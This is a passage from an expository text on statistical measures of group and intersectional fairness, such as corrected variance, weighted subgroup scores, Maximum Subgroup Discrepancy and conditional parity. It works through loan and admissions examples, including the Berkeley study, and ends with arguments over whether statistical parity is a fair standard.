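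Their paper is about how well a model performs for different groups, such as its accuracy for each group, rather than about rates in a dataset. Their argument also applies to dataset rates, such as approval rates, because the simulation assumes only that each group's figure is the number of successes divided by the number of people, that outcomes are independent, and that everyone in a group has the same probability of success.

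### Correcting the variance

Lum and colleagues could not derive a formula for the bias in most of the summaries, but they could for the variance. With K groups and an average observed rate of r̄, the variance between groups is

V = Σ(rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1).

Each observed rate has some sampling variance σₖ², the square of its standard error. The average value of rₖ² is pₖ² + σₖ², and the average value of r̄² is p̄² + Σσₖ²/K². The sum in V equals Σrₖ² − K r̄², so its average value is

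Σ(pₖ − p̄)² + Σσₖ² − Σσₖ²/K.

Dividing by K − 1 turns the first term into the true variance and the other two into Σσₖ²/K. The observed variance is therefore too high by the average squared standard error, and subtracting an estimate of that average removes the bias. William Cochran published this estimator in 1954. For two groups, this is the correction already described for the gap between A and B.

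In the loan dataset, the rates of the six subgroups have a variance of 0.0160 and an average squared standard error of 0.0037. Subtracting the second from the first gives a corrected variance of 0.0123. The correction lowers the standard deviation, which is on the same scale as the rates, from 0.13 to 0.11. For the three groups defined without sex, it lowers the standard deviation from 0.10 to 0.09.

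The correction estimates each group's squared standard error as r(1 − r)/n, which is too low by a factor of (n − 1)/n. For a group of 50 this hardly matters. For a group of one, the estimate is always zero, so the method subtracts nothing for the group that contributes the most noise. Lum and colleagues simulated groups no smaller than ten, but they note that many combinations of race and ten-year age band in the Adult data contain a single person.

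### Why resampling needs a second correction

An analyst who wants an interval for the variance may bootstrap it, but resampled rates vary almost twice as much around the true rate as the original ones. If a group's true rate is p and its observed rate is r, the variance of a resampled rate around p has two parts:

- The original sample contributes p(1 − p)/n.
- Resampling contributes the average of r(1 − r)/n, which is p(1 − p)/n × (1 − 1/n).

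The total noise variance is p(1 − p)/n × (2 − 1/n). Subtracting only p(1 − p)/n leaves nearly half of it, so Lum and colleagues subtract the whole amount from each bootstrap sample, using that sample's rates. They call the result the double-corrected estimator.

They tested it on 5,000 people in 100 groups, with group sizes either all equal to 50 or ranging from 10 to 90. The true values were either 0.8 for every group or spread from 0.1 to 0.9. A 95% interval should contain the true variance in about 95% of simulations. Over 1,000 simulations, the results were:

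| Group sizes | True values | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When all the groups were truly equal, neither of the first two methods ever produced an interval that included zero. With groups of 50, chance alone gives identical groups an average observed variance of 0.16/50 = 0.0032, or a standard deviation of nearly six percentage points.

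Lum and colleagues then trained a model on the Adult data and compared its results across five races, eight age bands and their 40 combinations. In the test data, 86% of people were in the largest racial category and about 15 people were in the oldest age band. The correction mattered most for the true positive rate, the share of people with high incomes whom the model correctly identified. The uncorrected intervals for race and for age both excluded zero, while the double-corrected intervals both included it. The test data therefore could not establish a difference by race or by age, though one may exist.

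### Weighting by group size

The variance summarises all the groups at once and does not identify a disadvantaged one. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, instead look for the worst-treated subgroup, and give small subgroups less weight to deal with noise. Fairness gerrymandering is the pattern in the four-person table, extended to a whole population. If a decision-maker approves only Black men and white women, race and sex each show parity, but no Black women are approved.

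Their definition multiplies a subgroup's share of the population by the absolute difference between its rate and the overall rate, and requires the product to stay below a limit γ for every subgroup they consider:

P(S) × |P(Y = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S)| ≤ γ.

The subgroups may overlap and need not specify every attribute, so "women", "C" and "women of C" are all candidates. The score can also be calculated from the number of loans. At the overall rate of 42.5%, the 50 women of C would have received 21.25 loans, but they received 10. Dividing the shortfall of 11.25 loans by all 400 applicants gives their score of 0.028.

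By this score, A as a whole comes first.

| Group or subgroup | Approvals compared with the overall rate | Share × difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 15 more | 0.038 |
| C | 12.5 fewer | 0.031 |
| Women of C | 11.25 fewer | 0.028 |
| Men of B | 6.25 fewer | 0.016 |
| Women | None | 0 |

Multiplying each subgroup's disparity by its share of the dataset keeps noise from growing as subgroups shrink. In a dataset of 10,000 people with an acceptance rate near 50%, the rate of a subgroup of 100 has a standard error of 0.05, and that of a subgroup of 2,500 has a standard error of 0.01. After multiplication by their shares, the errors are about 0.0005 and 0.0025. Kearns and colleagues prove that, with enough records, the sample scores of all the subgroups are close to their true values at the same time, provided the subgroups are defined by a limited family of rules. Some limit is needed because the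 set of all refused applicants always has an acceptance rate of 0%, so parity could not be required for every possible set of people.

Finding the worst subgroup can still take a long time. Kearns and colleagues show that the search is as hard as the general problem of predicting the decisions from the protected attributes alone. Under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can solve every case, but common prediction algorithms often do well in practice.

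Foulds and colleagues object that weighting by group size discounts the people who most need protection. In their example, a majority has a rate of 80% and a minority has a rate of 10%. If the minority's share is m, its score is 0.7 × m × (1 − m).

| Minority's share | Difference in rates | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.175 |
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.063 |
| 1% | 0.70 | 0.007 |

Each minority member is treated the same way in all three rows. Foulds and colleagues also calculated the score for every group in the Adult data and found that it tended to rise with group size. The largest score determines the result, so a small minority will seldom affect it.

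Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that their definition allows an analyst to ignore very small groups, and argue that estimation makes this necessary. The weighted score is useful for measuring how many decisions are affected, but poorly suited to measuring how badly a group fares. It also does not establish whether a gap is statistically significant. Ferrara and colleagues, who developed the size-adaptive test, plotted the score for all subgroups in COMPAS and Adult and found that no single cut-off separated the statistically significant gaps from the others.

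Foulds and colleagues prefer differential fairness, a measure without weights that takes the logarithm of the largest ratio between any two subgroups' probabilities of the same outcome. A subgroup with no approvals would make the ratio infinite, so they add a small number α to each count. With α = 1, a subgroup of five people who were all refused has a smoothed approval rate of 1/7, or 14%.

The choice of α can determine the result. With α = 1, a subgroup of one has a smoothed rate of either 33% or 67%, even if the lender approves 5% of all applicants. Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026) make this criticism in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, noting that the measure becomes uninformative when there are many protected attributes.

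### Minimum sizes and many tests

A simpler remedy is to leave out subgroups below some minimum size. The analyst has to choose that size, and a low minimum does not remove much noise. If a subgroup has ten people and a true rate of 30%, its observed rate has a standard error of 0.14. The standard error falls below 0.05 with 100 people, but few datasets have that many in every combination of race, age and sex. Lum and colleagues warn that dropping small groups may further marginalise already marginalised people.

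For a dataset as a whole, Duong and Conrad recommend the subgroup measure if every subgroup is large enough for statistically significant conclusions, and the separate-attribute measure otherwise. Under this rule, one tiny subgroup would stop an analyst from comparing the large ones. It seems better to compare the subgroups that are large enough and list the others with their counts.

Significance tests account for each subgroup's size, but an analyst who runs many of them will get false alarms. If the 34 subgroups in COMPAS all had the same true rate and the tests were independent, there would be an 83% chance of at least one result with a p-value below 0.05. Kearns and colleagues raise the same concern about earlier work that searched all possible subgroups.

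The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the subgroups that an analyst reports:

1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the i-th p-value with 0.05 × i/m.
3. Find the last p-value that is no larger than its limit, and report that subgroup and all those before it.

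Comparing each subgroup in the loan dataset with everyone else gives these results. The intervals are Wald intervals for simplicity, although the size-adaptive test would switch to its Bayesian method for the subgroups of B and C.

| Subgroup | Rate | Everyone else's rate | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women of A | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Men of A | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | −0.01 to 0.21 | 0.08 |
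| Women of B | 50% | 41.4% | 0.09 | −0.06 to 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Men of B | 30% | 44.3% | −0.14 | −0.28 to −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Women of C | 20% | 45.7% | −0.26 | −0.38 to −0.13 | 0.00004 |
| Men of C | 40% | 42.9% | −0.03 | −0.17 to 0.12 | 0.70 |

The result for the men of B is significant on its own. With six tests, however, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0083 and the second smallest at most 0.0167, so only the result for the women of C remains significant after either correction. The corrections also increase the risk of missing real gaps, and that risk rises with every attribute the analyst adds.

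### Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy

Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy*, compare the make-up of two sets of people, such as those who were approved and those who were refused. For each subgroup, they take its share of one set minus its share of the other. The Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy (MSD) is the largest absolute value of this difference over all subgroups:

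MSD = max |P(S | Y = 1) − P(S | Y = 0)|.

As in Kearns and colleagues' definition, a subgroup may specify some attributes and leave others open. The two sets can also be a training dataset and a census, and the MSD then shows which subgroup the training data represent worst.

In the loan dataset, group A makes up 58.8% of approvals (100 of 170) and 43.5% of refusals (100 of 230). The difference of 0.153 is the MSD. The difference is 0.128 for group C and 0.115 for the women of C.

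The ranking matches that of the weighted score, and Němeček and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that it always will. For any subgroup, the difference in shares equals the weighted score divided by P(Y = 1) × P(Y = 0), which is the same for every subgroup. Here the divisor is 0.425 × 0.575 = 0.244, so a weighted score of 0.0375 gives a difference of 0.0375/0.244 = 0.153. The MSD therefore discounts small groups exactly as the weighted score does. The values of the two measures can still be very different, since the divisor is 0.25 when half of the outcomes are favourable and about 0.01 when 1% are, so a limit that suits one dataset may be far too strict or too loose for another.

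*humancompatible.detect* (Matilla, Němeček and colleagues, 2025), which presents a software toolkit for finding the MSD, includes an example of the discount. Approvals are equal across three races and across four age bands, but the decision-maker rejects everyone who is both Blue and under 18. The toolkit correctly identifies this subgroup and returns a value of 0.111. If none of them were approved, this means that they make up a ninth of all refusals, not that their approval rate is 11 points too low.

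The main claim for the MSD concerns sample size. If each protected attribute has two values, a subgroup can require one value, require the other or leave the attribute open, so d attributes give at most 3ᵈ subgroups. The margin of error needed to cover all of them at once depends on the logarithm of their number, which grows only in proportion to d. The 2025 paper proves that, with a probability of at least 1 − 2δ, the true MSD exceeds the sample MSD by no more than

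4 × √((2d + ln(2/δ)) / 2N),

where N is the size of the smaller set. With 14 attributes, a margin of 0.10 at 95% confidence takes about 26,000 people in the smaller set. With 28 attributes it takes about 48,000, although the number of possible subgroups rises from 4.8 million to 23 trillion. Commonly used distances between whole distributions, such as the total variation distance, can need a number of records that grows exponentially.

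Even with linear growth, the guarantee is not useful for small datasets. The loan dataset has four yes-or-no attributes, one for sex and three for group membership, and its smaller set has 170 people. The margin is 0.76, so the theorem guarantees only that the true MSD is below 0.92.

In practice, estimates of the MSD were much more stable than the theorem guarantees. Němeček and colleagues tested it on ten comparisons drawn from US Census data, with between 3 and 14 protected attributes. Samples much smaller than the full data gave similar values, whereas estimates of the total variation distance kept changing as they added records. The largest comparison had 5.77 billion possible subgroups. Their program uses mixed-integer optimization, which can prove a solution is the best without checking every subgroup, and it nearly always finished within ten minutes. They excluded subgroups with fewer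 than ten records.

### Significant excess

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) combines the size of a gap and the evidence for it in one measure, the significant excess. The paper uses the size-adaptive test to get a confidence interval for the difference between a subgroup's rate and everyone else's. The subgroup's significant excess is the distance from zero to the nearer end of that interval, or zero if the interval contains zero.

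With the Wald intervals above, the women of C have an excess of 0.13, since their interval ends at −0.13. The men of B have an excess of 0.006, and the other four subgroups have none. The average over all six subgroups, 0.02, is the score for the whole dataset. Unlike a list of significant results, the score is higher when a subgroup passes the test easily than when it barely passes, and it is on the same scale as the rates.

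Noise has little effect on this score. If a subgroup's true gap is zero, its average absolute difference is about 0.80 standard errors, but its average excess is about 0.02 standard errors. The excess is zero in 95% of samples and usually small in the rest. This may be why the paper does not adjust the intervals for the number of subgroups when it calculates the score, though it uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure when it counts violations.

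The score understates real gaps because it subtracts nearly two standard errors from each one, so the 26-point gap for the women of C counts as 13 points. If the dataset had four times as many people with the same rates, their excess would rise to 20 points. A lender with few records therefore gets a better score than an equally unfair lender with many, and scores are comparable only between datasets with subgroups of similar sizes.

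A subgroup too small to produce a significant result always scores zero, as the five refused applicants from D would. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real disparity in a small subgroup can go uncounted. On German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 loan applicants, the paper split the records in half and formed 32 subgroups averaging about 16 people each. Almost no gap in an ordinary model's decisions was significant, but with so few people per subgroup, this is weak evidence that the model was fair.

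Publishing the intervals with the score helps readers tell a small gap from an imprecise estimate. The men of C have an excess of zero because their interval runs from −0.17 to 0.12, which is consistent with a gap almost as wide as the one between A and C. An interval from −0.01 to 0.01 would give the same score, but it would be good evidence that the men of C fared about as well as everyone else.

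## From a disparity to a finding of discrimination

The lender approved 50% of the applicants from group A and 30% of those from group C. To conclude from this gap that the lender discriminated against C, an auditor has to accept four claims:

1. The two groups' rates in the records differ.
2. Chance does not explain the difference.
3. No legitimate characteristic of the applicants explains it.
4. A gap without such an explanation is wrongful.

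The disparity supports only the first claim, and a significance test supports the second. The other two need information and arguments beyond the two columns the measure uses.

### Rates depend on who applies

A group's approval rate can change even if the lender's behaviour does not. Suppose a charity encouraged 50 more people from C to apply, most of whom had little chance of a loan, and the lender approved five of them. C would have 35 loans instead of 30, but its rate would fall from 30% to 23%, and its disparity with A would grow from 0.20 to 0.27. An auditor should therefore ask how applicants came to apply before taking a gap as a sign of how the lender treats them.

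The gap between A and C is statistically significant, but that only makes chance an unlikely explanation. The p-value would be the same whether the lender disliked applicants from C or those applicants had lower incomes.

### Conditional parity

Suppose that 200 men and 200 women apply to a college with two programmes.

| Programme | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90 of 150 (60%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
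| Second | 10 of 50 (20%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |
| Both | 100 of 200 (50%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

The overall admission rate is 20 percentage points higher for men than for women, the same gap as between A and C, yet each programme admits both sexes at the same rate. The gap arises because three quarters of the men chose the programme with the higher admission rate and three quarters of the women chose the other one.

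In this example the outcome has conditional parity, a condition that Ritov, Sun and Zhao (2017), in *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning*, define for any kind of outcome. For a yes-or-no outcome and a characteristic E, it requires that

P(Y = 1 | Z = i, E = e) = P(Y = 1 | Z = j, E = e)

for all groups i and j and every value e. People who share the characteristic must have the same rate whatever their group, while people with different values of E may have different rates. Ritov and colleagues explain the idea with a woman who complains that a consulting firm treats her worse than the men in her position. By comparing herself only with those men, she accepts that the firm may treat other positions differently.

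### The unexplained difference

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Handling Conditional Discrimination*, turned the same idea into a number. They split the signed difference d between two groups' rates into a part that a legitimate characteristic explains and a part that it does not. For men and women, the explained part is

dₑ = Σ P*(e) × (P(E = e | men) − P(E = e | women)),

where the sum runs over all values of E, and P*(e) is the rate that people with the value e would have had under equal treatment. The unexplained difference is what remains:

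dᵤ = d − dₑ.

In the college example, the explained part is 0.60 × (0.75 − 0.25) + 0.20 × (0.25 − 0.75) = 0.20, which is the whole gap, so the unexplained difference is zero. The three researchers returned to the measure in a 2013 journal article, *Quantifying explainable discrimination and removing illegal discrimination in automated decision making*.

If a programme admits men and women at different rates, the analyst has to choose a value for P*. Žliobaitė and colleagues use the simple average of the two sexes' rates. Their example has 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

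| Programme | Men admitted | Women admitted | Average of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50 of 200 (25%) | 120 of 800 (15%) | 20% |
| Computer science | 360 of 800 (45%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 40% |
| Both | 410 of 1,000 (41%) | 190 of 1,000 (19%) | |

The gap is 0.22. The explained part is 0.20 × (0.20 − 0.80) + 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.12, which leaves 0.10 unexplained.

An alternative for P* is each programme's overall admission rate, which is 17% for medicine and 43% for computer science. The unexplained difference would then be only 0.064. Žliobaitė and colleagues reject this choice because medicine's overall rate is low partly because most of its applicants are women, whom the college treats worse. Using that rate would therefore attribute some of the bias against women to the programme's high standards. Their simple average relies on the assumption that, because of bias,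 the college admits about as many men it would otherwise reject as it rejects women it would otherwise admit.

With a little algebra, their formula takes a simpler form:

dᵤ = Σ w(e) × (P(Y = 1 | men, e) − P(Y = 1 | women, e)),

where w(e) is the average of the share of men and the share of women who have the value e. The unexplained difference is therefore an average of the gaps between men and women who share the characteristic. Both programmes in the last table have a gap of 0.10, so the average has to be 0.10.

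Gaps in opposite directions cancel in this average. If men were 10 points ahead in medicine and 10 points behind in computer science, the unexplained difference would be zero, although neither programme treated the sexes alike. An analyst should therefore report the gap for each value of the characteristic as well as the average.

### The Berkeley admissions study

The best-known real case is graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which received 12,763 applications for autumn 1973. It admitted 44% of the 8,442 men and 35% of the 4,321 women. The nine-point gap is about ten times its standard error, so chance cannot account for it.

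Peter Bickel, Eugene Hammel and William O'Connell examined the admissions department by department in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (1975). Of 85 departments, four admitted women at a significantly lower rate than men, and six admitted men at a significantly lower rate than women. After pooling the departments and adjusting for how hard each was to enter, they found a "small but statistically significant bias in favor of women". Women had tended to apply to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex.

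The textbook authors Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give the figures for the six largest departments.

| Department | Men's rate | Women's rate | Men who applied | Women who applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
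| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

More than half of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A and B, which admitted over 60% of their applicants. The men's overall admission rate is 14 points higher than the women's. The formula of Žliobaitė and colleagues gives an unexplained difference of about −0.035, so women were about 3.5 points ahead once department is taken into account. Nearly all of that lead comes from department A, because the gaps in the other five departments nearly cancel out.

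Other ways of averaging give similar answers. Freedman and colleagues weight each department by its total number of applicants and get admission rates of 39% for men and 43% for women. *Conditional Demographic Disparity (CDD)*, the documentation for an Amazon Web Services tool, describes a measure that compares a group's shares of the rejected and accepted applicants instead of admission rates. Women made up 46% of the rejected applicants and 32% of the accepted ones, a difference of 0.14. The tool calculates this difference within each department and averages the results, weighted by number of applicants, which gives about −0.02 for the six departments.

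### The same disparity with and without an explanation

The loan dataset includes each applicant's credit history, but the table of counts leaves it out, so either of two very different lenders could have produced the approval rates of 50% and 30%.

| | A, strong history | A, weak history | C, strong history | C, weak history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender | 90 of 150 (60%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 15 of 25 (60%) | 15 of 75 (20%) |
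| Second lender | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 5 of 50 (10%) |

The first lender treats people with the same credit history alike, so the unexplained difference is zero. The second lender's applicants from A and C have equally good histories, so the unexplained difference is the full 0.20. Both lenders have a statistical disparity of 0.20 and the same significance test result.

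Even the second lender may have a good explanation. Suppose 75% of its applicants from A and 25% of those from C had steady jobs, regardless of credit history. If the lender approved 80% of applicants with both a strong history and a steady job, 40% of those with only one of the two, and nobody with neither, it would produce the rates in the table while treating equally qualified people alike. An auditor without employment data would find an unexplained gap of 20 points.

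d'Alessandro and colleagues state the general problem. To establish that group membership caused a decision, an auditor has to compare people who are alike in every other respect that affected it, including respects that nobody recorded. This is feasible for a software model, because the auditor knows all its inputs and can run the same application twice, changing only the group. It is much harder for records of human decisions, where a manager may have interviewed the applicants and formed an impression that appears in no column.

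An unrecorded characteristic can also hide discrimination. For example, applicants from C might have better jobs than applicants from A with the same credit history, but the dataset might not record jobs. A lender who approved both at the same rate would then be holding C to a higher standard, even though the unexplained difference would be zero.

Adding more characteristics makes this less likely but leaves fewer people in each comparison. With four bands of credit history, five of income and three purposes for the loan, there are 60 combinations, and the 300 applicants from A and C would average five in each. Žliobaitė's survey describes some ways around this:

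- Analysts can group applicants with similar characteristics into clusters and use the cluster as E.
- They can estimate from the characteristics how likely each applicant is to belong to C, divide the applicants into five ranges of that probability, and compare A with C inside each range. If the estimates are good, the two groups have a similar mix of characteristics within a range.
- In situation testing, they take each refused applicant from C and find the most similar applicants in A and in C. If the approval rate among the similar applicants from A is higher by more than a chosen margin, they count the refusal as discriminatory. The result is the share of refused applicants from C whom the lender appears to have treated unfairly.

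Situation testing comes closest to identifying individual victims, but its results depend on how the analyst defines "similar" and on the margin and number of neighbours the analyst chooses.

### When the explanation carries discrimination

All of these methods assume that the characteristic is a legitimate reason for treating people differently. If it isn't, the calculation hides part of the discrimination.

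Redlining is the clearest example. In the two districts from the earlier example of missing group labels, suppose the lender approved 83 of A's 160 applicants in the North and 17 of its 40 in the South. For C, it approved 7 of 20 in the North and 23 of 80 in the South. Accounting for district lowers the difference between A and C from 0.20 to 0.15. If property prices in the South make loans there riskier, district legitimately explains five percentage points of the gap. If the lender rates the South lower because people from C live there, the counts are the same but those five points are part of the discrimination.

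If a variable completely separates the groups, a measure that controls for it cannot detect any disparity between them. Žliobaitė imagines a city where white and non-white residents live in separate neighbourhoods, and a lender approves everyone in the white neighbourhood and nobody in the other. Each applicant gets the same decision as the neighbours, so a measure that compares people with similar addresses detects no unfairness, although the disparity between the groups is 1. Ritov and colleagues make the same point about American car insurers, who have long charged more in neighbourhoods with mostly minority residents. Where postcode is a good proxy for race, conditional parity given postcode is an empty requirement, because insurers can still discriminate by postcode.

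A model can also turn a neutral characteristic into a proxy. In one simulation, Žliobaitė and colleagues gave both programmes the same standards, but the college added five points to every man's test score and subtracted five from every woman's. They then deleted the column for sex and trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, on test score and programme. Programme had no effect of its own on admission, but when men and women mostly chose different programmes, the tree learned to use it as a stand-in for sex. The researchers therefore state that their method assumes past decision-makers discriminated only directly. If an earlier lender had used district in this way, the method would count the resulting disparity as explained.

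Sometimes the characteristic is legitimate but people acquired it unfairly. Bickel and his colleagues suggested that earlier schooling and upbringing had steered women applying to Berkeley towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects. An auditor of the admissions committees could accept department as an explanation for the disparity, but someone studying why fewer women earn doctorates could not. Similarly, if C's applicants have weak credit histories because other banks refused them for years, the first lender in the table has not itself discriminated against them, but its decisions prolong the effects of the other banks' discrimination.

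The decision-maker may also have created the characteristic that the comparison holds fixed. If the consulting firm promotes fewer women than men and pays everyone in the same position equally, a comparison within positions will show no pay disparity. An auditor who suspects bias in promotions has to compare employees as they were before the promotion decisions.

According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), conditional parity lets a decision-maker who alone chooses the explanatory characteristics game the system, so domain experts or lawyers should choose them. Žliobaitė and colleagues likewise assume that a law or an outside expert has nominated them. When they accepted the "relationship" column in the Adult data as an explanation, a large part of the income gap between men and women disappeared. But the values in that column include "husband" and "wife", so it largely records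 sex. Working hours are a better candidate, since the women in Adult worked 36.4 hours a week on average and the men 42.4. That too is open to argument if women work fewer paid hours because they do more unpaid work at home.

Rejecting every explanation that correlates with the protected attribute would avoid the problem, and the belift ratio, a measure described in Žliobaitė's survey, has this effect. But it would also mean finding that the college with the 60% and 20% programmes discriminates merely because women preferred the more competitive one.

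Sometimes the characteristic to control for is clear but the data are missing. Ritov and colleagues discuss an American Civil Liberties Union finding that a Black adult in Washington State was 2.8 times as likely as a white adult to face a misdemeanour charge for cannabis. They object that this figure alone does not show that the police targeted Black people, because the two groups might use cannabis at different rates. Comparing only people who use cannabis would address this, but it requires a measure of use that does not come from the police, since arrest records already reflect where the police looked. Lenders face a similar problem because the most relevant fact about applicants is whether they would repay, and a lender learns this only about those it approves.

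### A gap that wrongs nobody: the Bank data

A disparity may remain after every attempt to explain it and still not be discrimination. The Bank dataset records telephone calls in which a Portuguese bank tried to sell term deposits, which are savings accounts that hold money for a fixed period. Of 875 students, 275 (31%) took out a deposit, compared with 638 of 9,254 blue-collar workers (7%). The disparity of 0.25 is larger than the one between A and C and about 15 times its standard error.

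The accusation of discrimination would be weak even if the clients' ages and savings did not explain the disparity, because the outcome records the client's decision. The bank did not refuse anything to a blue-collar worker who declined a deposit. If the bank had pressured people who would soon need their money into making deposits, the students, not the blue-collar workers, would have grounds to complain, and the disparity would still be 0.25.

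Occupation is also a doubtful choice of protected attribute. It is not among the grounds that Žliobaitė takes from European directives, although it can be a proxy for age, which is, since students are mostly young and retired people mostly old. A discrimination case against the bank would concern the bank's own choices, such as whom it phoned and what terms it offered. The records include only people it phoned, so we cannot tell from them whom it chose not to phone.

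Researchers use the Bank data to test methods for measuring and reducing disparities, and it serves that purpose well because it has twelve groups. But reducing the disparity in this dataset would not correct an injustice to any of the clients.

### Parity without fairness

Equal rates do not establish the absence of discrimination either. If the lender's staff had talked 40 of C's 70 unsuccessful applicants out of applying, the records would show 30 approvals among 60 applicants from C. C's approval rate would then be 50%, the same as A's, although C would have received no more loans.

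Ritov and colleagues point out that unequal treatment can also cancel out in the overall rates. In the second example from Žliobaitė and colleagues, medicine admits 25% of men and 15% of women, and computer science admits 45% of men and 35% of women. If three quarters of the men and one quarter of the women apply to medicine, the college admits 30% of each sex. The disparity is then zero, although women's admission rate is 10 percentage points lower than men's in both programmes.

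Dwork and colleagues describe three further ways in which a decision-maker can satisfy parity and still treat people unfairly.

An employer that ignores group membership can select the wrong candidates from a minority even when it hires equally from both groups. Suppose the minority's culture steers its most talented students towards science and engineering and its less talented ones towards finance, while the rest of society does the opposite. If the employer looks for talent among economics students, it will hire the strongest candidates from the majority and weaker ones from the minority. A "blind" procedure is meant to ignore group membership, so it can make this error.

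The second is deliberate bad selection. A lender could raise C's rate to 50% by lending to the 20 refused applicants who were least likely to repay. When they defaulted, the lender could cite the losses as a reason to stop lending to C. Dwork and colleagues call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and mention a milder version in which firms interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the best ones.

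The third is choosing different kinds of people within each group. An advertiser might show an advertisement to equal shares of two groups, but select people likely to want the product from one group and people unlikely to want it from the other. Exposure then satisfies parity, but nearly everyone who clicks belongs to the first group. In the four-person table of age and sex, parity also holds between the groups but not within them.

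In each case, an auditor cannot detect the problem from the protected attribute and the outcome alone. The auditor would also need to know how qualified the chosen people were, or who never applied.

### Whether parity is the right standard

These counterexamples show that parity is not sufficient for fairness. Whether fairness ever requires it is a separate question.

Dwork and colleagues prefer a rule that treats similar people similarly. The rule assumes a distance between any two people, from 0 for people alike in every relevant way up to 1. Two people's chances of approval may differ by no more than the distance between them. Dwork and colleagues prove that the largest gap in approval rates that this rule allows between two groups equals the "earthmover distance" between the groups, which is the least average distance that members of one group would have to move to give it the same make-up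 as the other.

Suppose the distance between an applicant with a strong credit history and one with a weak history is 0.40. The first lender's applicants from A are 75% strong and those from C are 25% strong. Half of C would have to move from weak to strong to match A, so the earthmover distance between the groups is 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.20. The lender's gap of 0.20 is therefore the widest the rule permits. If the two groups had the same mix of credit histories, the rule would require parity.

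Dwork and colleagues do not consider the similarity rule sufficient when groups differ. In one of their examples, a minority makes up 10% of the population, and 90% of its members have low credit scores, compared with 10% of everyone else. Showing a worse loan offer to everyone with a low score seems fair, since people who are better able to repay get the better offer. But a hostile advertiser could replace the worse offer with an insulting message and drive away 90% of the minority while losing only 10% of its other customers. Dwork and colleagues therefore also propose a method, which they call "fair affirmative action", that imposes parity between the groups and applies the similarity rule only within each one.

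Much of the disagreement is about whether the recorded differences between groups are real. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian, 2016) distinguishes the qualities that ought to matter, such as a person's ability to repay, from the records that stand in for them, such as a credit score. Under the assumption that "what you see is what you get", the records are accurate, so people with similar scores should get similar decisions, and enforcing parity would mean treating equally reliable borrowers differently. Under the assumption that "we're all equal", the groups do not differ in the underlying quality, so a gap in their scores must be a measurement error, which parity corrects. The dataset cannot show which assumption is true, because it contains only the records.

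Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, give two counterexamples to the natural rule that statistical parity should be required if, and only if, the groups' differences in relevant features come from social injustice or measurement error. They conclude that the justice of the differences cannot by itself determine whether to require parity.

The rule could fail with loans. If C's members have low incomes because of past injustice, the rule calls for equal approval rates, but giving families loans they cannot repay would harm them further by leaving them in debt. The rule can also fail in the other direction, because parity may be right even where the groups differ for innocent reasons. Ritov and colleagues, who consider parity too crude in general, accept it for admission to public secondary schools, which should be open to all local children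 regardless of background. Schools often achieve this with a lottery.

Tim Räz defends parity more directly in *Group Fairness: Independence Revisited* (2021). He reexamines the arguments against parity made by Dwork and colleagues and in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), by Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro, and finds them rather weak. Hardt and his co-authors object that a lender could meet parity by approving qualified people in one group and random people in the other. They also object that where groups repay at different rates, parity rules out even a perfect predictor, one that approves exactly the people who would repay.

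The first complaint shows only that parity needs to be combined with other requirements, which is true of most tests of fairness. The second is stronger, but its strength depends on what is being predicted. If the target is repayment, a perfect predictor is attractive. If the target is a past decision, such as whom companies hired in a market that favoured white men, a perfect predictor would reproduce the bias that a parity requirement is meant to prevent.

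Brian Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) argues that fair prediction does not require parity, or almost any other statistical criterion. Hedden imagines people who each hold a coin labelled with its exact probability of landing heads, and who are randomly assigned to two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads whenever the labelled probability is above one half. Suppose that one room has twelve coins marked 0.75 and eight marked 0.125, and the other has ten marked 0.6 and ten marked 0.4. The algorithm predicts heads for 60% of the people in the first room and 50% in the second, though half the coins in each room are expected to land heads. It violates parity, but it uses the best possible evidence about each person and ignores the rooms, so it is hard to see whom it treats unfairly. Hedden rejects every criterion considered except calibration within groups, which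 requires, for example, that about 75% of the people given a 75% chance turn out positive in every group.

Hedden's argument is about whether the prediction itself is fair. The conditions that produced the differences may still have been unjust, or someone may use the predictions unjustly, and people who measure disparities in loans often care about these injustices.

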